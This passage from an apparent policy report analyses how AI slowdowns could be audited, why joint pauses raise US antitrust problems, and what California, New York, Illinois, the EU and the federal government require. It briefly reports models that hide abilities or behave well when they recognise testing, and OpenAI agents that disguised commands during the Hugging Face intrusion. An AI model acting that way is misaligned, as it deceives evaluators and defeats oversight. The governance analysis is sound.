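| 4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, even small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million a year |

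They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 soon for the most advanced companies. METR's position at Anthropic seems closest to level 2. At level 3, auditors could examine any system or decision, but Anthropic does not share its models' architecture with METR.

A promise to slow down is mostly a promise about training runs, and auditors working below level 3 can't expect to find a major run that the company hasn't disclosed. To find one, they would have to track what the company's chips did and when. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 if serious investment began soon. Until then, auditors can confirm that the disclosed runs are as slow as the company promised, but they can't rule out others. Evaluators who work inside the company may do somewhat better than their audit level suggests, because a very large run is hard to hide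 from people in the same building.

The costs are small for a frontier developer, but analysing a complicated incident may cost more than these figures. In its six days at OpenAI, METR used about $400,000 of computing credits, as much as a whole audit at level 1 costs.

### Who pays, and who is qualified?

A company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms for every audit, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and its auditor. At level 3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

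METR is funded by donations and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face inquiry but accepted computing credits. According to Stan Ventures, OpenAI compensates outside assessors with money or subsidised computing and says this never depends on the results.

Donations make evaluators less dependent on developers, but Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who examines them, and evaluators can do little without access. Close relationships can also raise doubts about an evaluator's independence. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before choosing it as an assessor, and thinks Goodfire's work resembles a contractor's.

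There are also few qualified auditors. METR tests models before release, reviews Anthropic's reports, works inside Anthropic, has agreed to examine OpenAI's largest training run, and investigated the industry's best-known incident. If it makes a mistake or falls out with a company, few others could take its place. It has to protect what it learns. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, but believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Companies also worry that evaluators could take their secrets to rivals.

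An organisation that works with several developers can at least compare them. For its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control. A joint assessment like this helps more with the collective-action problem than four separate audits on different terms, because each company can see how the same outsider judged its rivals.

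### Models that behave well for the auditor

Even an independent auditor with full access may get a false result. A test shows only what a model did on that occasion, and a model that recognises that it is being tested can hide an ability or behave unusually well. Evaluators often look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning.

That evidence is becoming less reliable. In December 2026, AISI reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. AISI does not think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet. Auditors can also examine a model's internal workings and training data, but this requires the access that companies are most reluctant to give. A clean result from a short test should therefore count for less as models improve.

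### When nobody can act on a bad result

METR can publish its findings, but unlike a bank regulator, it can't order a company to change or stop a training run. When it found in May that Anthropic's argument about automated AI R&D was inadequate, Anthropic's policy didn't require the company to change course. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision about whether a risk assessment is good enough.

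OpenAI has a safety committee with more power over releases than an outside auditor has. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes Zico Kolter, who leads the committee, as saying it twice formally requested that models be delayed. Kolter reported no resistance from the company. An auditor could take a bad result to the committee, but it is still part of OpenAI's own governance, and the public doesn't know when or why it requested the delays.

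Publishing a bad result can hurt a developer even without a regulator, because employees may object and customers may go elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the AI systems they buy and insurers to take AI risks explicitly into account, so that careless developers would pay more for insurance or lose sales.

But publishing an accurate bad result can also make a race worse, because careful developers may speed up if nobody can make the careless one change. In the earlier assurance game, a developer does better by being cautious only if it is more than 50% confident that its rival will be cautious too. An accurate audit that lowers its confidence from 60% to 40% therefore gives it a reason to race. Similarly, Anthropic's promise to delay would no longer apply if there were evidence that a close competitor was careless.

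## Is it legal for competitors to agree on limits?

In the United States, a contract in which competing AI developers all promise to slow down under the same conditions might be illegal, and the companies that signed it might have to pay damages to their customers. Developers might want such a contract because an audit can show whether their rivals are careful today, but not whether they will still be careful next month.

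### Why a joint pause resembles a cartel

Suppose a town's only two bakeries would both earn more if both charged high prices. Each is tempted to undercut the other, so both end up charging less. This is a collective-action problem for the bakers, but it benefits their customers, and antitrust law forbids the bakers from solving it by agreeing on prices. AI developers who want to slow down together face a problem with the same structure, and their case for an agreement is better than the bakers' only if the public would gain from it too.

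Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on such agreements, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains somebody, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains. Courts judge most agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts condemn them without considering the reasons for them. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers, or restrict output by supplying less than they otherwise would.

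A joint pause looks like a restriction of output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes it as an agreement, in form, among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. Such an agreement can affect customers even if it doesn't mention prices. If the leading developers all hold back better models for six months, customers have to keep using the old ones, and each developer has less reason to lower its prices.

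The developers could still argue for the rule of reason. An earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), notes that courts sometimes decline to condemn an output restriction outright if they have little experience with that type of arrangement, or if the product could not exist without some cooperation. Sports leagues are the usual example of a product that requires cooperation, because teams must agree on rules before they can play. Developers have sold AI models for years without agreeing on how fast to improve them, so they would have to argue that courts have little experience with this type of arrangement.

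### Why safety may not be a defence

Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to consider the developers' most important argument, that competition between them is dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Act rests on a judgement by Congress that competition gives better results, so an industry can't defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is too dangerous.

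This is awkward for AI developers, who argue that competition makes them less careful. Felstead thinks a court might treat frontier AI more leniently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never dealt with the developers. But a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer. The developers might do better to stress how narrow their restraint is. The engineers banned bidding on every project, safe or not, while a pause could cover only models that fail a certain test and could end once the developer has fixed the problem.

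The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue over an agreement between competitors, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their loss. If 20 million subscribers showed that a six-month pause made their subscriptions worth $2 a month less, their loss would be $240 million and the companies would owe $720 million. Felstead argues that the prospect of years in court deters companies even from cooperation they could probably defend.

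### Coordinated pausing, step by step

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out the most developed proposal for a joint pause. Felstead sets out its five steps. Suppose, for example, that developer A finds that its new model can help a novice make a biological weapon.

1. Every developer has its frontier models tested for dangerous capabilities, and A's model fails.
2. A stops training that model. It also stops developing and releasing similar models and does not publish related research.
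3. The other developers learn of the discovery and do the same with their own similar models and research.
4. Researchers analyse the capability, and the developers put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The legal trouble begins at step 3, when developers B and C stop work because of a result from A's model. Until then, one company has held back its own product, which it may do for any reason. A broad definition of "similar" makes the pause safer but takes more products off the market.

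Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme:

| Version | How well it binds | Antitrust exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing under public pressure | Poorly, because any developer can carry on | Low, because nobody has agreed to anything |
| A contract among developers to commission tests, notify one another and pause | Well on paper, if breaking it has consequences | Highest, because a court may find it illegal per se |
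| Separate contracts with a shared auditor, who tells all developers to pause when one model fails | Fairly well, because the auditor decides when a pause starts | Intermediate |
| A legal requirement to pause | Best, because it also covers developers who would never sign | None for obeying the law |

The contract among developers may be less binding than it seems. Courts generally won't enforce an illegal agreement, so a developer that wanted to leave could argue that the contract was illegal and therefore void from the start.

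The shared auditor removes the direct contract between rivals, but each developer still promises to stop when another's model fails. Felstead thinks an independent auditor using objective tests, with no discretion over the result, would help the companies argue for the rule of reason. Recent cases about pricing software show how uncertain this is. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), in July a federal appeals court revived a claim that Atlantic City casinos had colluded through shared software, partly because each allegedly knew that its competitors also supplied private data. Another appeals court had rejected a similar claim about Las Vegas. A judge might compare the Atlantic City software to an auditor who collects secrets from every developer and tells them all when to stop.

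Felstead's most important point is that a plaintiff could use the features that make a pause credible as evidence of an agreement. A developer will trust a pause more if its rivals have made a firm commitment, must report failed tests, submit to verification and face consequences if they cheat. Developers that merely watch one another and behave alike, without an agreement, do not break Section 1. But a developer that can rely only on its rivals' past behaviour has much less reason to pause.

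A developer can allow some verification without an agreement by admitting embedded evaluators and letting them publish what they find, as Holland & Knight observe. Its rivals then learn how careful it is without promising anything in return. This helps in an assurance game, where a developer only needs enough confidence in its rivals, but it does not stop any developer from changing its practices later.

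An old promise in OpenAI's charter shows how little it may take for competitors to break the law. The charter says that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but it would presumably need the rival's consent to assist it, and Felstead thinks the resulting arrangement might be an illegal agreement to restrict output.

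### The dispute of 2026

In his September essay on pacing, Amodei acknowledged the problem and asked the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also called xAI). CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that the subscribers claim the companies agreed to slow down when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly backed the essay on the day it appeared. The plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

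The plaintiffs accept that AI may need to slow down for safety, but they call joint pacing a shortcut that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

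Public praise for a rival's essay is weak evidence of an agreement. The plaintiffs may also struggle to show that they lost anything, since Anthropic released a new model ten days after the essay. A judge recently dismissed consumers' claims against Google because they had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have existed (Legal 500). Still, the AI case is going ahead against all four companies for now. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported in November that the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the others.

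The companies describe their needs differently. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and did not need a waiver to do so, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Those talks appeared to concern safety work, not a general slowdown. AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption for a slowdown, Koenig (2026) reported in October in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

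Current and former officials were sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Mondaq quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." He meant that large companies might use both to keep out competitors. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, argued that AI is not exempt from existing laws and that those laws are sufficient to deal with dangerous products. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, also thought existing law could accommodate safety work, and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the same division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security, so developers don't need an exemption for it.

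These views allow for cooperation, but they do not settle Amodei's question, because none of the four said that developers could agree on how fast to improve their models. An official can believe that safety research is lawful and still consider a joint slowdown a cartel.

### The exemption in Congress

Some lawmakers proposed going further. In June 2026, Representative Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed an exemption that would let companies exchange information about listed AI security risks, such as weapons, loss of human control and theft by hostile states. It would also let them coordinate on delaying or limiting the development or release of AI if they first notified the Attorney General and the FTC in writing. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, submitted a nearly identical amendment to the annual defence bill (Congressional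 Record, 13 July 2026), but theirs required notice only to the Attorney General.

A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove it acted in good faith and for almost no other purpose. It would also need internal controls to keep its staff from using a rival's information commercially. Under Latta's version, the Attorney General or the FTC could ask a court to stop cooperation that was in bad faith or unreasonably harmed competition.

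But the companies would only need to give notice of a pause, not get permission for it. The House text sets no time limit, requires no outside test of the danger, and keeps the notices secret from the public. Its explicit ban on price-fixing and dividing up markets applies only to the information-sharing provision. The listed risks include a Chinese company copying a model by questioning it, which threatens the developers' profits as well as national security.

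The wording may not even protect the companies. It exempts the exchange of "information or assistance" to coordinate a delay, so a plaintiff could argue that it covers the talks but not the delay.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. An exemption was still only a proposal in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether one was needed. Most opposed it but wanted guidance from the agencies, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One expert warned that weighing safety against competition would be beyond the agencies' expertise and arguably contrary to *Professional Engineers*.

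### What companies can do without a new exemption

Companies already have several ways of reducing their legal risk, though most offer little help with a pause.

| Route | What it offers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | A general account of the cooperation that the agencies will usually leave alone | States and private plaintiffs can still sue |
| Business-review letter | The Justice Department's current intentions about one specific plan | The department can decline to answer or change its mind |
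| The 2014 statement on cyber threats | Reassurance about sharing technical information on attacks and defences | Does not settle questions about output or release dates |
| Research joint-venture law | The rule of reason, and actual instead of triple damages | Excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products |
| Defense Production Act, section 708 | A defence against antitrust claims for agreements that the president initiates | The Attorney General must find the agreement necessary for national defence |

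Guidance would be the quickest general remedy, but the agencies withdrew their main guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. They were still working on new ones in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) reports that the newest Justice Department guidance on AI, announced on 3 December, concerns how prosecutors judge a company's compliance programme. The guidance does not cover what developers may agree with one another.

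Restoring the old guidelines would not be enough to protect a pact among the leading AI developers. Under those guidelines, regulators promised not to challenge most groups with a combined market share of 20% or less, or research groups that faced at least three independent rivals with comparable projects. The leading developers' combined share would be too large, and they would probably have too few comparable rivals.

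A business-review letter suits a specific plan better. Developers could jointly send the Justice Department their tests, notification rules and conditions for ending a pause. The department could say that it does not currently intend to sue, say that it will sue, or decline to state its intentions. The third answer would leave the companies more exposed than before, since they would have described their plan to the prosecutor and received no assurance.

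The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 would protect much joint testing and research, but it expressly excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or provision of a product. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests amending the Act to allow pauses tied to specific dangers, with a public process, a time limit and a way to review them.

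Section 708 offers the strongest existing protection. The Attorney General must consult the FTC's chairman and find that a less restrictive arrangement would not achieve the same defence objective. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* adds that the government must ordinarily publish the agreement and report on its effects every year. President Trump has used this power for munitions and nuclear energy. The protection depends on formal approval, so signing a safety accord at the White House would not be enough.

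### Sharing information and agreeing on speed

Developers have the most legal freedom when they share safety information. If one finds a new way around its filters, it can probably warn the others, much as banks warn one another about hackers. Developers can probably also share accident reports, testing methods, and techniques for making models behave as intended. They should leave out prices, customers and product plans.

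Agreeing on the speed of development, release dates or a shared limit on computing power is much riskier, because it directly limits what customers can buy. Holland & Knight contrast an agreement to slow development with an agreement to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. The second is easier to defend, but it may not slow anyone down.

Common capability thresholds fall between the two. Developers could agree to use the same test and publish the results, while each decides for itself how to respond. If they also agree not to release any model above a certain score, they are restricting output. Testing a rival's unreleased models carries risks too, because a developer may learn what the rival plans to sell and when. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only public ones, and Felstead suggests that they may have done so to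 avoid this problem. A shared auditor could reduce the risk by reporting only whether each model passed.

European law may be stricter about exchanges of information between competitors. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) quotes a European Commission official as saying, about pricing algorithms, that the Commission can act against concerted practices or exchanges of information without proving a formal agreement. If the Commission took the same view of AI, developers might break the law just by telling one another their release plans. The European Union does exempt some joint research, but one benefit it expects from that research is a quicker launch of new products, which a pause would delay.

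### The cartel objection

Critics of joint pacing can accept that the danger is real. An agreement can make the public safer and the companies richer at the same time, and outsiders may not be able to tell which reason came first. If all the leading developers pause, each can spend less on its next model without losing customers to the others, and the current leader keeps its lead. The companies would get these benefits even if the models turned out to be harmless.

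Shared thresholds can also keep out competitors. *The "Safety" Cartel*, an article in the newsletter aicentral, argues that a company that helps set a threshold also influences when a rival's model may be released. Its main example is Project Glasswing, the consortium in which Anthropic gave selected defenders exclusive access to Mythos Preview. Critics have argued that this arrangement could violate the Sherman Act. There was a good reason to restrict the model, since defenders needed a head start over attackers, but every company left out of the consortium also had to compete without the model.

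The leading companies also have financial ties. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI and Amazon has a valuable stake in Anthropic, while both investors also develop AI. One of the Chamber's experts pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some smaller technology companies fear a waiver would strengthen the largest ones. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse".

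Supporters can reply that a pause on new models would leave the old ones on sale, so the developers could still compete on price. Open-weight developers also tend to catch up within months, so a small group would find it hard to exploit its customers for long. But for the same reason, its pause would not contain a dangerous capability for long. A pause that included every serious competitor would reduce the danger much more, but it would also make the group much more effective as a cartel.

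Outside verification does not remove this difficulty, because an auditor can also help members of a price-fixing cartel find out whether the others are cheating. It therefore matters what the auditor verifies and when the restriction ends. A pause that begins when a model fails a published test and ends when the developer fixes the fault is harder to use for profit than one that lasts until the companies decide they are ready.

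Felstead and Mondaq propose safeguards that follow this reasoning. They say an exemption should cover only specific dangers and expire after a fixed time. Companies should keep making their own commercial decisions, exchange as little sensitive information as possible, and check whether their rules shut out smaller competitors. Latta's amendment has some of these protections, but section 708 is a better model for a pause because it requires prior approval and published agreements.

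Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring every developer to stop at specified thresholds, because a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its rivals. On 30 November Anthropic proposed a law of this general kind, whereas OpenAI's proposal relies on an agreement among developers, which Section 1 may forbid.

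## What does the law already require of every frontier developer?

Binding rules avoid the antitrust problem of a voluntary pact. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union already have laws about the most capable models, and each law imposes the same duties on every developer it covers. But none sets a common capability threshold. They all let each company choose its own, though the EU gives a regulator the power to demand more.

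### Publish a framework and follow it

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, protects its model weights and uses outside assessors. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. Normally every three months, it must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. It may not make materially false statements about these matters or punish safety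 staff who report a serious danger.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping control. A company must describe its approach to these risks and follow it, but the approach can be strict or lax. This is a weaker requirement than the one Anterola and colleagues describe, which is that companies must mitigate such risks.

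Under the law, a developer may disregard dangerous information that people can already find in a similar form, but only if they can find it somewhere "other than a foundation model". It therefore can't leave a danger out of its assessment by arguing that its model adds little marginal risk because a rival's chatbot gives the same help.

SB 53 also makes voluntary promises enforceable. A large developer that breaks its own framework can owe up to $1 million per violation, though only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. But the company may change the framework whenever it likes if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The company's lawyers have a reason to keep the framework vague, because the state can't fine the company for failing to make a precise promise.

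Before passing the bill, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. It is therefore unclear whether a developer would have to report an incident like the attack on Hugging Face. Accounts of that attack mention no deaths or injuries, and nothing close to $1 billion of damage.

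The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This category may fit because OpenAI's agents disguised some of their commands and the test concerned hacking rather than deception, but a company could argue that it does not.

The public will learn little about how well the reporting works. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first summary, due from January 2027, will be anonymised.

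### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California does, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

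The main differences concern reporting and supervision. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical incident, starting when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The starting point matters because OpenAI saw warning signs for weeks before it connected the Hugging Face intrusion with its own agents. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

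To build or operate a frontier model in New York, a large developer must also file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The statement only identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. The developer does not have to show that its model is safe.

A New York state centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced models and help the regulator review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Attorney General also announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The regulator can require further disclosures, but the Act does not let it lower a company's threshold or stop a release.

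The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter. It required an annual independent audit and covered some smaller models that a developer had spent at least $5 million distilling from a frontier model, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. It also prohibited large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have set a common but vague minimum.

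The final version has none of these provisions. Dropping distilled models leaves a gap in the law, because training one may take far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

Illinois restored the audit requirement. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed a similar law in July 2026, the first in any state to require an annual independent audit of large developers. The auditor must be independent and have access to all necessary materials (DLA Piper, 2026). Under an earlier text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor assesses whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties. A company with a high threshold could therefore pass the audit by following that threshold exactly.

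Illinois will require the audits and frameworks starting in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have effectively created a national standard because developers release their models across the country.

That standard may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold federal money from states with burdensome rules. Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety* explains that the order does not override state law as an act of Congress can. But the order makes the future of these laws less certain. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

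### What the European Union adds

The EU's AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. It imposes heavier duties for models with *systemic risk*, roughly those at least as capable as the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. These duties apply whatever the developer's revenue, even if it publishes the model's weights.

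The EU AI Act requires the developer to test the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure, whereas SB 53 mainly requires a company to describe its approach and follow it. But the EU Act does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

A Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives more detail. Companies can follow it, or choose another way, to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign it that summer, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter covers the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signatories must set measurable risk levels, justify them, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators.

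Companies in Europe still write their own thresholds, but they have to defend them to the European Commission. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and access to models, order a company to reduce risks, and impose fines. The Act also lets the Commission restrict or withdraw a model.

| | California | New York | European Union |
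|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers using over 10²⁶ operations, with revenue over $500 million | The same | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Outside review | Company describes how it uses outside assessors | The same, plus evaluations by a state centre | External evaluators in most cases under the Code; Commission can test models |
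| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who chooses the threshold | The developer | The developer | The developer, but the Commission can order more protection |

The EU comes closest to solving the collective-action problem, because one regulator can compare all the developers and require more of the least careful. But its powers are new, and the duties applied for a year before the Commission could investigate or fine anyone (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

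The European Commission says the AI Office's first choice for checking compliance is technical discussions with companies. These discussions may well improve a company's safeguards. But if they are private, rivals cannot see what the regulator demanded, so they have little reason to slow down too.

The AI Office may also have too few people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030. According to the article, a proposed delay to other parts of the AI Act would not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

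### A model just below its developer's threshold

Suppose that developers A and B have equally capable models. In each company's trials, novices who use the model write laboratory plans that score 1.9 times as high as plans written without it. A's framework requires stronger biological safeguards when that ratio reaches 2, and B's requires them at 1.8. Both companies release their models without the stronger safeguards.

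A has not violated SB 53 if it publishes its threshold and a fair summary of its assessment. B has broken its own framework and could owe up to $1 million. The two releases are equally dangerous, but only the company with the stricter policy faces a penalty. Next time, B could raise its threshold to 2 and publish a reason. Anterola and colleagues describe how one company's weaker trigger can pressure others to match it.

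The trial may not show that A's model is below 2. If the sample was small, the true score could lie anywhere from 1.4 to 2.6. A could reasonably conclude either that the model had not crossed the threshold or that it might have. SB 53 protects reasonable statements made in good faith, so the state would find it hard to challenge the first conclusion, which is more convenient for A.

An auditor in Illinois would probably confirm that A had followed its framework. New York's reviewers could criticise the choice of 2 but could not change it. In Europe, the AI Office could test A's model itself and order A to add safeguards. A common minimum of 1.8 would require both companies to add safeguards without anyone first having to prove the case for them. That number would be partly arbitrary, but neither company could gain an advantage by choosing a laxer one.

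Even a common threshold needs a penalty large enough to deter violations. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, any penalty above 1 would make caution the better choice. Suppose an early release without safeguards is worth €500 million to a company with a turnover of €50 billion. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of that gain. For this company, the maximum European fine would be €1.5 billion, which would deter the release if the chance of paying it were above one third.

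### Federal control without published rules

The federal government has moved much faster than the states. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for examining the most advanced models before release. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) explains that security agencies were to build a classified test of a model's cyber abilities, and that developers could ask whether an unreleased model qualified for the system. Because the test measures cyber abilities, the model in the biological example might not qualify. The order explicitly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

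Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, and reportedly gave it as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening.

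Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 returned only for approved American organisations.

On 26 June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration reportedly approved a broad launch on 8 July.

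In *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026), Adam Conner calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". Conner works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, which published his reasoning in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). No single step created a licensing system, but in practice the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when its developer may release it to the public. After what happened to Anthropic, other developers can hardly treat a request to wait as optional.

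*What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from another think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the same conclusion in June. Strictly speaking, the executive order didn't create this power, because export controls already existed, but the distinction may matter little to a developer with a model ready for release.

The best argument for the system is its speed, because a government that can act only by passing a new law may often be too late. The Commerce Department had two models offline within hours, whereas New York's law will take effect about 18 months after the legislature passed the first version. In that time, at AISI's estimated rate, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles almost four times.

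But outsiders cannot judge whether the government used its power well. The administration finished its framework in early August and did not publish it. In October, Conner still listed as open questions which models the framework covered and who had access to it. Anthropic and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders argued that other available models could already do what had alarmed the government. This argument from marginal risk may have been right, but outsiders cannot compare Fable 5 with its rivals without a published test.

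Secrecy also makes it harder to rule out a political motive. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and the two were still in court. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raises the suspicion that the administration was using regulation to punish a company it disliked. But a senior White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate.

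Several critics do not object to the power itself. The article in Transformer accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe release. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, thinks formal review of the largest models may already be necessary, but expects case-by-case decisions to favour well-connected companies.

The system is an impressive but unreliable answer to the collective-action problem. Within two weeks the government had held back models from two close competitors. Those companies might have broken the law if they had agreed to do this themselves. Yet a careful developer still can't predict whether its rivals will face the same demands, and may even fear that the government will stop its model and let a competitor's through. A published test would remove much of this uncertainty and still allow emergency action, if the government had to give its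 reasons soon afterwards and a court could review them.

### Paying for harm afterwards

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes. Governments do not need to choose a capability threshold in advance, because each developer has to weigh the possible damage against the cost of preventing it. Liability also applies to developers that would never sign a voluntary agreement.

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Both sides can cite OpenAI's own account, in which the agents exploited unknown flaws but OpenAI had left the tests unmonitored. SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws, so a developer may owe more than the law's $1 million penalty.

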